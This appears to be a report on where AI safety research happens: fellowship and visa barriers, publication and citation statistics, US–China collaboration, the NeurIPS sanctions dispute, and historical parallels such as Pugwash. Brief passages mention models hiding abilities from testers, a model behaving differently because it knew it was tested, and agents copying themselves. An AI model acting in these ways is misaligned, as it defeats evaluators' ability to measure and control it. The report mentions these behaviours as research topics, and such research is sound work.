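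Other programmes leave applicants to arrange their own visas. Anthropic's 2025 fellowship call required applicants to have or obtain the right to work full-time in the United States, Britain or Canada, and the company did not sponsor visas. The rule is the same for all nationalities, but it excludes promising graduates in Lagos or Dhaka much more often than those in Toronto. Chinese applicants may also be subject to the 2020 proclamation if a place in the United States depends on a J visa.

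Figures on fellows' nationalities are scarce. An informal count covers 647 current fellows and alumni of nine programmes, 487 of them from MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal, which have run mainly in Berkeley, London, Oxford and Cambridge. About a fifth of the 647 did more than one fellowship, including 13 who did both GovAI and ERA. About 30, or 4.5 percent, went on to work at frontier companies outside their safety teams. The count was quick and relied partly on AI tools and on a subjective judgement of who works in safety, so the figures are rough.

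In the 2024 survey *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 78 percent of the former fellows who answered about their publications said the work "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Alumni may overstate this out of gratitude, but if even half of these answers are right, the fellowship affects which papers get written. The survey does not show whether the fellows would have studied other subjects if they had stayed at home.

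### Who is left out

The ETO figures show that much of the work takes place outside the hubs, but little of it is highly cited. The last column gives highly cited articles as a percentage of each country's total.

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Highly cited articles | Highly cited, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 48.1 | 1,643 | 14 |
| China | 6,772 | 35.5 | 916 | 14 |
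| Germany | 2,588 | 32.3 | 264 | 10 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 37.8 | 313 | 13 |
| India | 2,327 | 13.0 | 100 | 4 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 39.8 | 209 | 14 |

India published almost as many safety articles as Britain, but its articles received about a third as many citations each. Part of the gap arises because India's annual output grew about sixteenfold over the period, so many of its articles are recent and have had less time to collect citations. Differences in quality may explain some of it too. A researcher far from the hubs also has fewer colleagues who will read a draft or mention it to a well-known author. The figures are not enough to separate these causes.

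No African or Latin American country is among the ten largest producers on ETO's list, where Japan is tenth with 931 articles. The count includes only work in English, so it probably leaves out some Latin American research.

Governments' testing institutes show a similar imbalance. Kenya was the only African founding member of their international network, and Brazil set up an institute later, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. No contributor to the 2025 Singapore Consensus, a document on research priorities, was from an African or Indian institution, and the only Latin American link was a French-Chilean research centre. India's IT ministry and the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab joined the 2026 edition, but all 14 members of its steering committee work in North America, Singapore or China.

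People missing from these meetings might raise different questions. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that about 1 percent studied people, 0.8 percent used evidence from deployed systems and 0.4 percent audited a system. It argues that the field therefore overlooks the kinds of evidence used in most research documenting AI's harm to Black communities. Someone who had seen a welfare system wrongly cut off a neighbour might be more likely to study deployed systems, though nobody has tested whether a more international workforce would change these proportions.

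### Why newcomers take up the hub's questions

A newcomer usually needs money, a mentor and access to models, and most of these are in the hubs. The mentor typically proposes or approves the project. A fellow with ten weeks needs a question that existing tools can answer in that time, and those tools mostly come from earlier work at the same hub. The paper goes to readers who already care about the question, and one of them may offer the fellow a job.

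A fellowship's location can steer researchers away from a topic without anyone forbidding it. A fellow who wanted to study how farmers in Bihar use chatbots would struggle to find a mentor who could judge the work, and would spend much of the fellowship arranging interviews. Testing a public model on a benchmark is far easier. Funding also limits what fellows can study. The $8,000 a month that MATS provides for computing would cover a little over three days of the median OpenAI researcher's use of AI agents, so research that needs heavy use of the strongest agents is left to people inside AI companies.

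*Whose Safety?* offers some support for this account. Interpretability made up 35 percent of the papers, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) 19 percent and alignment training 18 percent. Almost 94 percent of the papers relied on automated metrics, compared with 69 percent of AI ethics papers. These subjects and methods suit a short project on a public model.

But other numbers in the same study don't fit this account well. Many of the best-known groups in Berkeley and London study control, deception, dangerous-capability evaluation and biological risk, yet these topics together made up only 28 of the 2,182 papers. These groups often publish in company reports, government documents and online forums, while 97 percent of the papers counted came from machine-learning and language-technology venues. The narrow mix of topics may therefore reflect what conference reviewers accept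 as much as what happens in Berkeley, since doctoral students in any city face the same reviewers if they want to publish at NeurIPS.

Organisations in research hubs also take their research questions abroad. FAR.AI, a Berkeley non-profit, brought together nearly 200 people from companies, universities and governments in Seoul in July 2026. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) names reliable measurement and enforceable standards as the common theme of the talks. The organisers chose the speakers, so the theme may reflect their own priorities as well as South Korean interest in these subjects.

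Selection also explains some of the pattern. People already interested in control research apply to Berkeley because Redwood is there, and they might have studied control wherever they lived.

### What Western and Chinese papers cover

Chinese safety research is growing quickly. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Most of the research groups are at universities, and it is unclear how much money reaches independent researchers.

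Chinese companies publish little about the safety of particular models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found safety results for 31 of them, and only nine of those appeared at or before launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, and the report gives no equivalent figure for American companies.

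Comparing research subjects across countries is hard, partly because Chinese uses *anquan* for both safety and security. A search for *anquan* papers therefore returns work on cybersecurity alongside work on alignment. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes a separate term, *anbao*, for security, to distinguish protection against attackers from the prevention of accidents. English usage is also unstable. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025 but kept testing models for much the same dangers.

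*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) measured which terms appear most closely with "safety" in American and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. In the American texts, they were robustness and reliability. In the Chinese texts, they were stability, testing, and rights and interests, and those texts concentrated on generated content and how providers should label it. Policy texts show what officials want regulated, which may influence grants but does not determine what a professor studies.

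American companies define dangerous capabilities and test for them, while Chinese companies acknowledge the practice but have not adopted it systematically, according to an analysis of more than 40 policy documents summarised in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The paper notes that Shanghai AI Lab's evaluations are closer to American ones. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes a similar divide among policymakers. Debate in the United States centres on whether frontier AI could threaten humanity, while Chinese policymakers largely regard it as powerful but governable.

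Researchers' papers differ less by location than this would suggest. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* lists Chinese work on safer protein models and on how readily AI agents copy themselves, both of which would fit easily into a London research programme. Concordia AI also monitors loss of control, and in May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated.

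Some Chinese research groups' specialities reflect what their leaders studied earlier. Chinese groups have worked on alignment among several interacting agents, a subject close to Yang Yaodong's doctoral research in London. Western researchers have long worked on similar problems. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the safety literature, found that a significant portion of it concerned safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error without causing harm in the process.

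### The Singapore Consensus of 2025

Singapore's government tried to get researchers from the competing countries to agree on a common list of problems. More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore on April 26, 2025, and the meeting led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

An eight-person committee wrote a draft before the meeting. Its members included Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley, and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. They drew on the *International AI Safety Report* and existing research agendas, sent the draft to every participant, and revised it over several rounds of comments. Participants contributed in a personal capacity.

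The document has the same headings as the 2026 edition, except for societal resilience. Because researchers use the same words differently, it defines terms such as "alignment" and "control" for its own purposes, without claiming that its definitions are better than anyone else's.

Its most useful idea for rivals is the "area of mutual interest", meaning research that developers gain from sharing even with competitors, much as Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but cooperate on aviation safety information. Examples in AI include some ways of verifying claims, standards for risk management, and agreed thresholds beyond which a risk demands action. An agreed threshold reveals little about how to build a model, unlike a method for drawing out a model's hidden abilities.

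The agenda was less neutral than the list of participants. All the companies and government bodies whose research priorities the committee names as sources are American or British: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American standards agency NIST. Chinese participants could amend the draft, but others had largely drawn up the initial list. Singapore was still a sensible host because its attempt to balance its technology strategy between the United States and China makes it acceptable to both, although Chatham House describes that attempt as a source of economic vulnerability.

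An agreed list of priorities does not fund research or oblige anyone to do it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges a related limit, that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents but developers need stronger incentives to use them. The 2025 document could fairly be judged by whether funders outside the hubs start paying for work on its priorities. It is too early to tell, and much of that work was already under way.

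### Two earlier migrations

Economists have studied two cases in which many foreign specialists arrived at once, to see how the subjects of a field changed. The newcomers widened the field in one case and crowded it in the other.

In April 1933 Germany's Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scholars from its universities, and some of the chemists went to the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger, 2014) compares the number of patents by American inventors in the émigrés' research fields with the number in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by Americans rose 31 percent in the émigrés' fields relative to the others.

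Émigrés might have headed for the United States because Americans were already taking an interest in their subjects. To account for this possibility, Moser and colleagues also used the fields of all the dismissed chemists, including those who never reached America, and again found a substantial increase in patents. The extra patents came mainly from people new to the émigrés' fields. Inventors who had worked in those fields before 1933 did not become much more productive.

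About 1,000 mathematicians left after the Soviet Union collapsed, and a little over 300 of them settled in the United States. They were especially strong in subjects such as differential equations. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians whose work overlapped heavily with Soviet specialities to those whose work did not. After the Soviets arrived, the first group published less, wrote fewer outstanding papers, and more often moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' own papers roughly made up for the loss, so they found no sign that the total output of American mathematics grew much.

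In a later paper, they found that American mathematicians tended to move out of fields that had received many émigrés rather than into them, so the arrivals changed what the Americans worked on.

Jobs probably explain much of the difference. Chemical firms could hire more inventors when a new field looked profitable, while universities had a limited number of mathematics posts and journals had limited space. AI safety partly resembles both cases. Its funding has grown, and companies, governments and non-profits are all hiring, but the number of experienced mentors cannot grow as fast as the number of trainees. Newcomers who all want to study interpretability on public models may crowd each other out, much as the mathematicians did. A newcomer who brings a neglected subject, such as attacks in languages that testers rarely check, has a better chance of drawing others into it.

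The migrations of 1933 and 1992 are not close parallels to AI safety, because most of those émigrés were trained specialists who already had their own research subjects. A 23-year-old on a fellowship usually has no subject yet and learns the one studied at the hub. The current system of entry is therefore less likely to widen the field than the arrival of an established researcher from Nairobi or São Paulo would be.

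### What concentration gains and costs

Concentrating researchers in a few places helps a small field that is short of time. An evaluator in London who finds an odd result can talk to people at Apollo or Google DeepMind that afternoon. Companies are more willing to share unreleased models with people they know, and newcomers can change jobs without changing cities. Spreading 600 technical researchers evenly over 30 countries would leave 20 in each, too few in most places to run a serious test programme.

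When researchers are concentrated in a few places, those who read the same papers and apply to the same funders can miss the same problem. This matters less for dangers that are the same in every country, such as a model that hides its abilities from testers, which is best studied wherever testers can examine the model. Concentration is a bigger problem when the danger depends on the setting, as it does with safeguards that weaken in regional languages or with AI in public services.

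Bringing more people to Berkeley would do little about that second kind of problem. Grants that let researchers work where they are would help more, provided applicants can propose their own questions, and so would long visits by hub researchers to places with different problems. The Singapore language tests are a modest example. Participants from 14 countries tried the apps in languages they knew and found weaknesses that an English-speaking team in California would have had little reason to look for.

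## What happens to collaboration when movement is restricted

Projects like Singapore's language tests need people in different countries who are able and willing to work together. A visa or travel rule can stop them from meeting, and it can also scare researchers it doesn't cover into dropping foreign partners. Scholars usually look for both effects in co-authorship, since databases list each paper's authors and where they work. Joint AI work by American and Chinese researchers grew quickly until about 2021 and has probably declined since, though how much depends on the measure.

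### Joint papers in AI

American and Chinese researchers co-write more AI papers than researchers from any other two countries. They produced over 46,000 in the decade to early 2025, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025), which used data from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. Stanford HAI counted 9,660 in 2021, five times as many as in 2010. American and British researchers co-wrote 3,560 that year.

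Growth in US–China AI collaboration had almost stopped by 2021. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) notes that the 2023 AI Index reported a rise of 2.1 percent between 2020 and 2021, the smallest since 2010. The 2023 edition also reported fourfold growth since 2010, while the 2022 edition had reported fivefold, so revisions to the data can change these figures considerably. The Emerging Technology Observatory found a rise of about 3 percent in the same year, when US–China collaboration across all subjects was already falling.

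AI seems to have followed the other sciences since then. The share of machine-learning papers with co-authors from different countries fell between 2020 and 2024, and *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* links the fall to less collaboration between China and the United States. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who analysed 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025, find that international collaboration peaked in 2017–2021 and call the years since 2022 a "strategic bifurcation". They find that China publishes the most, while the United States keeps more influence over the structure of the network.

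The United States and China already had different partners before the slowdown. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) covers nearly two million AI papers published up to 2021, and compares the links between countries with randomly shuffled ones to find those that stand out from chance. In the last five years of the data, the United States had such links with 46 countries on several continents, while China had them with 17, mainly neighbours and allies.

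### How databases count a joint paper

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Cross-Border Tech Research Metrics* uses the simplest method, counting a joint paper once for each pair of countries represented among its authors. A paper by authors at New York University, Oxford and Peking University adds one each to the US–UK, US–China and UK–China totals. If every contributor to the *2026 Singapore Consensus* counted as an author, that document would add a joint paper to 78 pairs of countries, because its contributors come from 13 countries. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, avoids this in *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* by giving each pair less weight when authors from other countries are involved.

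Both methods classify researchers by workplace, not nationality. A paper by a Chinese doctoral student at Stanford and a supervisor there doesn't count as a US–China collaboration, but their later papers do if the student takes a job in Beijing and the two keep working together. A wave of departures from the United States can therefore raise the number of joint papers for a few years. A rule that keeps students out may lower that number only much later, when some of them would have gone home and written papers with their former supervisors.

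Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists no known country for 39 percent of AI publications from 2024. That share jumped, probably because the source database changed. The American share of publications fell by 3 percentage points in the same year, and some of that drop may come from missing country data. When a paper doesn't state an affiliation, the database can infer one from the author's recent work, which could place recent movers in the wrong country.

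ETO's sources are mostly in English and omit many papers in Chinese. Americans and Chinese presumably write their joint papers in English, so the database includes most of those but misses much of what Chinese researchers write among themselves, which makes China look more dependent on foreign partners than it is.

### Falling shares, rising numbers

The share of a country's papers with a foreign co-author can fall while the number of such papers rises. In 2018, 26.6 percent of China's scientific papers, or roughly 110,000, had a foreign co-author, according to Scientific American. By 2023 the share had fallen by what appear to be 7.2 percentage points, but China's total output had grown to 759,000 papers. That works out to about 147,000 papers with a foreign co-author, about a third more than in 2018.

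*The Securitization of Science* (2026) reports that the internationally co-written share of China's papers fell between 2018 and 2022 in all 20 fields studied, by between 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology. American security policy is unlikely to have caused the decline in psychology, and the paper attributes a good part of the overall change to growth in research within China.

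But growth at home can't explain all of the decline in collaboration with the United States. ASPI analyzed more than seven million papers on 74 critical technologies, including AI, and found that the weighted volume of US–China collaboration peaked in 2019 and then fell. American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and slightly more than a quarter by 2024.

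ASPI also adjusts for growth by dividing the weighted number of joint papers by the geometric mean of the two countries' total output. If two countries publish 100 and 400 papers and write 20 together, their collaboration intensity is 20 / √(100 × 400), or 0.1. If both doubled their output but still wrote 20 together, it would fall to 0.05. On this measure, US–China collaboration is drifting back to its 2005 level. ASPI's measure is the right one for judging how closely the two research systems are connected, but the plain number of joint papers, which has fallen much less, is more useful for judging whether a Chinese evaluator can still find an American colleague to work with.

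### Joint papers in AI safety

The Emerging Technology Observatory's cross-border data include a series for AI safety. The observatory says it defined the subject by having staff label articles and refining the wording over several rounds. The series leaves out any year in which two countries produced fewer than 25 joint papers, because address errors could distort numbers that small. For most pairs of countries in a field this size, a blank may therefore mean anything from no joint papers to 24.

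Research on bias in AI offers a rough comparison. *Whose fairness?* (2026) found that the United States had 29 joint papers with Britain, 17 with Canada, 14 with Germany and 13 with China. Those 13 were about 3 percent of the papers with an American author and more than a fifth of the 60 with a Chinese one. A complete break between the two countries would therefore have affected a much larger share of Chinese bias research than of American. AI safety may have a similar but shrinking imbalance, since Chinese output of safety articles grew by 365 percent between 2019 and 2024 and American output by 66 percent, on ETO's broad definition.

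Much joint safety work is never published as a paper. Semafor makes this point about company research, and it also applies when a government institute tests a company's unreleased model. If a visa refusal ended that kind of cooperation, the loss would not appear in co-authorship databases.

### What earlier restrictions did to research

During the First World War, scientists lost contact with colleagues on the enemy side, and Allied scientists then kept Germans and their former allies out of many international conferences and associations until the mid-1920s. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger (2018) compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from their own side. The war disrupted both groups, so the difference between them is a fair measure of the effect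 of losing foreign research.

Scientists who had depended on foreign research published fewer papers in top journals and produced less work that earned Nobel nominations. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The loss was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of research as for those who had relied on the top 3 percent. The study can't cleanly separate the effects of the boycott from those of the preceding war, because scientists had already stopped receiving each other's journals in 1914.

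More recent restrictions worked mainly by putting scientists under suspicion. In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, began asking universities about grant holders with undisclosed foreign ties, most of them to China. *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) tracked the publications of more than 113,000 scientists from 2010 to 2021, comparing those who had co-authors in China with those whose foreign co-authors were elsewhere. After the investigations began, output fell among scientists with co-authors in China relative to the others. The gap was wider when the study took citations into account, and in fields with more NIH money and more collaboration with China.

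The NIH investigated a few hundred people, so most of the scientists whose output fell cannot have been under investigation. But the pandemic makes it hard to tell how much of the decline the investigations caused. Every scientist with foreign partners lost travel in 2020, and China kept its borders closed for longer than most countries, which would have hurt people with Chinese co-authors more even without the investigations.

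The US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, from 2018 to 2022. But according to ASPI, it mainly prosecuted academics who had failed to declare links with Chinese institutions on federal grant applications. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) cites work by Geng, Wu and Chen that found a substantial drop in US–China co-authorship, with smaller spillover effects on other Western countries' collaborations.

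*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used CVs and publication records to compare ethnically Chinese students with others before and after relations between the United States and China worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 16 percent less likely to take a doctorate in the United States, and those who did became 4 percent less likely to stay afterwards. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. Scientists in China began citing American research much less, while Americans cited Chinese research as often as before. Ethnically Chinese scientists working in the United States became 2 to 6 percent less productive, but using less American work did not, on average, make researchers in China less productive.

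These effects are real but modest, and they predate the pandemic, so it did not confound them. The 16 percent figure matters most for AI safety because people who study abroad for long periods form the ties that later collaboration depends on.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted in the winter of 2021–22. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65 percent worried about collaborating with China, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. An organisation that campaigns for Asian American scholars distributed the questionnaire, so people with a grievance were probably more likely to answer. Thinking about leaving also does not mean that a scientist will leave, as Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up suggests.

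Both findings can be true of the same people. A professor who stays in California but stops answering emails from Shanghai counts as retained in the talent data, even though they no longer connect the two communities.

Cutting government funding has had less effect on joint papers than one might expect. British government funding for research projects with China fell from £112 million in 2016 to £400,000 in 2022, according to ASPI, yet British–Chinese collaboration levelled off instead of collapsing, which suggests that many co-authors don't need a joint grant. Chinese researchers have also found other partners. Between 2005 and 2024, Saudi Arabia rose from 46th to eighth among the countries that work most intensively with China, and ties with Pakistan grew quickly, mostly in nanomaterials. These partnerships are poor substitutes for AI safety purposes, because neither country has much of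 a safety community.

There is some evidence that joint research is better. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, compared joint papers with similar papers from each country alone and found that the joint ones were cited more. This supports openness on grounds of scientific quality, but not necessarily safety, since a much-cited joint paper on training larger models could still make the world less safe.

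### The dispute over NeurIPS's sanctions clause

In March 2026 a rule change at NeurIPS nearly brought back something like the post-war boycott. The foundation that runs the conference is based in California and has to follow US sanctions law. It had previously barred submissions only from organisations on the Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals list, which officials often use against militants and drug traffickers. On March 23 it released a handbook for the 2026 conference that explicitly tied submissions to US sanctions, according to Caixin Global (2026).

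The handbook linked to a government search tool that covers many more restrictions than that list. Baptista reported for Reuters that the new policy would have banned papers from researchers at any entity under US sanctions. Caixin Global lists Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision among the companies concerned.

Two days later the China Computer Federation, the professional society for the country's computer scientists, called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers or provide services such as reviewing. Some people outside China also refused. Jiang Nan of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, who had reviewed for the conference since 2020, declined to review.

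On March 27 the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the largest body for Chinese scientists and engineers, stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026. It redirected the funds to Chinese conferences and to foreign ones that respect Chinese scholars' rights. It also stopped counting NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements in applications for its projects. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) reported that CAST would no longer recognise the papers, but CAST's *Statement* (2026) still accepts their academic influence if the relevant Chinese societies evaluate them fairly.

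NeurIPS reversed the policy the same day. It blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers, said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations, and took responsibility for the error (NeurIPS, 2026). According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, it apologised and changed the link, which now leads to a Treasury page listing sanctioned people and companies. The old restriction stayed in force.

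The order of events suggests that the boycott worked, though an honest mistake might have been corrected without one, and researchers elsewhere were complaining too. Chinese bodies had a lot of leverage. In the Carnegie China sample, 41 percent of the authors at NeurIPS 2025 worked in China, so a sustained boycott would have removed a large part of the programme. The breach doesn't seem to have lasted among the organisers, since the 2026 committee includes people from Peking University and Ant Group. Repeating the author count for the 2026 conference, which opens in Sydney on December 6, would make it clearer whether Chinese authors stayed away.

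Sanctions law can restrict ordinary scientific work even without a mistake in a handbook. According to Caixin Global, the Treasury clarified in 2004 that American journals may review and copy-edit papers from sanctioned parties, but that substantially rewriting a paper or co-authoring one with them could be a prohibited service. In 2019 the publisher IEEE restricted Huawei researchers and had to back down after protests. In both disputes an American organisation interpreted its legal duties too broadly and corrected itself when scientists objected. A smaller organisation that has no lawyer and would lose less from a boycott might leave the broad rule in place.

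### Visas and split conferences

Researchers can struggle to attend a conference even if it accepts papers from everyone, as many of the Africans invited to the 2018 Black in AI workshop found. Researchers who are refused visas miss their talks and, less visibly, the chance to meet future co-authors.

In 2012 the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting at the last moment because of Hurricane Isaac. Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *Lost in the Storm*, compared pairs of people who would have met there with pairs from other years and another conference. They found that a meeting raises the chance that two participants will write together by 16 percent. That chance is tiny for any given pair, so the effect amounts to a small number of papers per conference. The study is still good evidence that meeting in person matters, because the hurricane was unrelated to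 how much anyone wanted to collaborate.

Conference organisers have tried to reduce visa problems by choosing different locations. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, chose Ethiopia for 2020 but moved online because of the pandemic, so the location's effect on African attendance is unknown. In 2025 NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City to its main one in San Diego, citing growing attendance and some participants' difficulty getting visas. NeurIPS drew about 26,400 people that year by Stanford HAI's count, more than twice as many as any other AI conference.

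The main site of NeurIPS 2026 is outside the United States, in Sydney, with official satellites in Atlanta and Paris. This is the first time the conference has run at three sites. According to NeurIPS, the organisers accepted 102 workshops, with 48 in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta, and nearly all the workshop teams got the city they asked for.

When a conference is split across Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, a researcher in Shanghai who can't get an American visa can go to Sydney or Paris, and a Chinese engineer in California who might not get back in after a trip abroad can go to Atlanta. But the two won't meet in person, and even a shared video session is awkward because Atlanta is 16 hours behind Sydney. If enough people choose their site because of visa restrictions, a split conference will let almost everybody attend but end many of the meetings between Chinese and American researchers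 that made attending worthwhile.

The invited talks in Paris lean towards mathematical foundations, explainability and climate, while those in Sydney lean towards scientific discovery and industry. A safety researcher interested in explainability has a reason to choose Paris whatever their nationality, so the difference in topics could offset some of the sorting by passport. None of the sites is in Africa or Latin America, so a researcher in Lagos needs a visa for all three.

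### What carries over to AI safety

Much of the damage after 1914 came from losing access to foreign journals, and published AI safety research faces no close equivalent. Researchers who can't travel can still share preprints and open testing software across borders, and some can work remotely, as Kai Chen planned to do. Judging by Wu and colleagues' results on citations, keeping researchers at home probably does little to stop others from reading their work.

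The boycott most hurt those who relied on the best foreign research, and much of the best AI research is now done inside leading companies and not published. A British evaluator with early access to an American model learns things that aren't in any preprint. If the employee who would have explained them can't travel, or export rules keep a foreign colleague away from the model, there is no public version to use instead. Remote access helps only where the company and its government allow it.

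The studies of suspicion probably apply best to AI safety, because they concern how people behave rather than how papers circulate. AI safety may be even more vulnerable than medicine was. The co-authorship study of safety and ethics researchers found that few people link the field's separate communities. Several of those who link China and the United States are of Chinese origin, and the NIH and China Initiative cases suggest that some of them would cut contact without being ordered to. A joint paper on how to verify a safety claim gives a prosecutor little basis for a case, but its author may not want to take the risk, particularly with a green card pending.

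Exit rules can stop researchers from meeting in third countries, which the American cases did not. During the China Initiative, a scientist in Beijing who was wary of visiting Boston could still meet American colleagues in Singapore or Europe. If China requires a leading engineer to get approval for every trip, as Bloomberg's sources describe, moving a meeting to a neutral country or splitting a conference between three continents doesn't avoid the restriction. Organisers would have to hold the meeting in China, where some American companies may not want to send staff who know their unpublished methods.

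When the United States and China restrict movement, third countries become more valuable to everyone whom neither government has restricted. Zhang and colleagues recommend supporting what they call "bridge" nations. Singapore is the obvious candidate in AI safety. It isn't among the ten largest producers of safety articles, but it ranks seventh for highly cited ones, with 165, and these average more citations than those of any other leading country except the United States. Students who would once have gone to California may already be strengthening Singapore's research, if Flynn and colleagues' results for other English-speaking countries apply there. Singapore will mostly bring together academics and government testers, because employers and governments are least willing to let the Chinese and American staff who know most about the strongest models talk to each other.

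## Whether ties between researchers lead governments to cooperate

Supporters of open borders hope that ties between researchers will help rival countries cooperate, because scientists who trust one another and agree on the dangers may persuade their governments to do so. Political scientists have debated this idea since the early 1990s, mostly in relation to nuclear weapons and the environment. AI provided a new case in 2026, when the United States and China agreed to hold talks while it was getting harder for researchers to travel between them.

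### Haas's theory of expert influence

The best-known version of the idea is in *Introduction*, the political scientist Peter Haas's opening essay for a collection on knowledge and international agreements (Haas 1992). Haas calls a network of recognised experts an epistemic community if its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. The members can come from different disciplines.

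According to the theory, a government facing an unfamiliar technical problem may not know what it should want, because the result depends on other governments' choices and on consequences that nobody can fully estimate. Officials therefore ask experts to interpret the problem. If experts in several countries belong to the same community, they give similar advice, and their governments' aims move closer together. Some experts then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where they help write rules that can outlast the conditions that produced them. Researchers' moves between countries could help at the start of this process, since people who trained together are more likely to interpret a problem the same way.

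Haas describes governments as "uncertainty reducers as well as power and wealth pursuers", and argues that how far they follow experts depends heavily on the balance of power between governments. In the collection, John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement between Britain and the United States after the Second World War found that experts could agree only on matters removed from political fights.

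The contributors tested the theory by tracking policymakers' beliefs over time and comparing countries where experts were active with countries where they were not. Few later scholars were as careful. Cross (2013) complains in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most of the research focuses narrowly on groups of scientists and single cases. A single case that ended in agreement can show that experts were involved, but not that governments would have failed to agree without them.

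AI safety researchers as a whole fit Haas's definition of an epistemic community poorly. They disagree about what counts as AI safety, and they lack firm standards of evidence. Apollo Research, for example, found that its test results were unreliable because the model was aware of being tested. The few dozen scientists who sign joint statements on severe risks fit the definition better.

### Pugwash and the 1972 treaty

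The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits them with influencing several agreements, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, but does not show how they did so.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a good test because its reasoning is not obvious. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only two missile-defence sites each, with at most 100 interceptors per site. The argument for these limits was that one side's defences would push the other to build more missiles to get through them, and might tempt a country to strike first if it thought it could stop the weakened retaliation. The Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann put this argument to a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964. Three years later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin,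 flatly rejected it when American officials raised it at a summit in New Jersey. By 1972 the Soviet Union had accepted it, and the treaty's preamble says that limiting defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons.

According to Haas, Soviet scientists took the argument home and gradually persuaded their leaders. Haas lists nuclear arms control, which Emanuel Adler studied for the collection, among the cases where experts framed the issue first and got the result they preferred.

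Another explanation is that the two governments limited missile defences out of self-interest, and scientists only supplied the wording. Both governments had good reasons to stop spending, whatever their scientists thought. By the end of the 1960s the Soviet defences around Moscow were expensive and easy to overwhelm, while the Americans were about to build a more advanced system. The Soviet Union had also nearly caught up in long-range missiles, so it had a position worth protecting. The American system survived a Senate vote in 1969 only because the vice-president broke a tie.

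The timing suggests that Soviet interests mattered more than the scientists' argument for limiting missile defences, since Kosygin dismissed the argument when it didn't suit those interests and the government accepted it when it did. But interests alone don't explain why the two sides strictly limited defences while only temporarily freezing offensive missiles. The scientists' argument gave them a reason to treat defences as more urgent, and after eight years of discussion it was familiar in Moscow. It probably affected the terms of the agreement more than whether the governments reached one.

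The case also suggests that such influence does not require open borders. Soviet scientists needed official permission to go abroad, and their government chose who went to Pugwash, but a few approved travellers who could reach the leadership were enough. The government's control even helped, because the leaders had reason to trust people they had chosen.

### American and Russian weapons laboratories

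The United States suspected the Soviet Union of breaking a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the two sides disagreed about how to measure the size of an explosion. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists come to its test site and measure an explosion. The United States ratified the treaty two years later, after the governments had added detailed rules for checking compliance.

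Some of the same people met again after the Soviet Union collapsed. In February 1992 the directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited one another. Within two years their staff were running joint physics experiments, and from 1994 they worked together to secure nuclear material at Russian sites.

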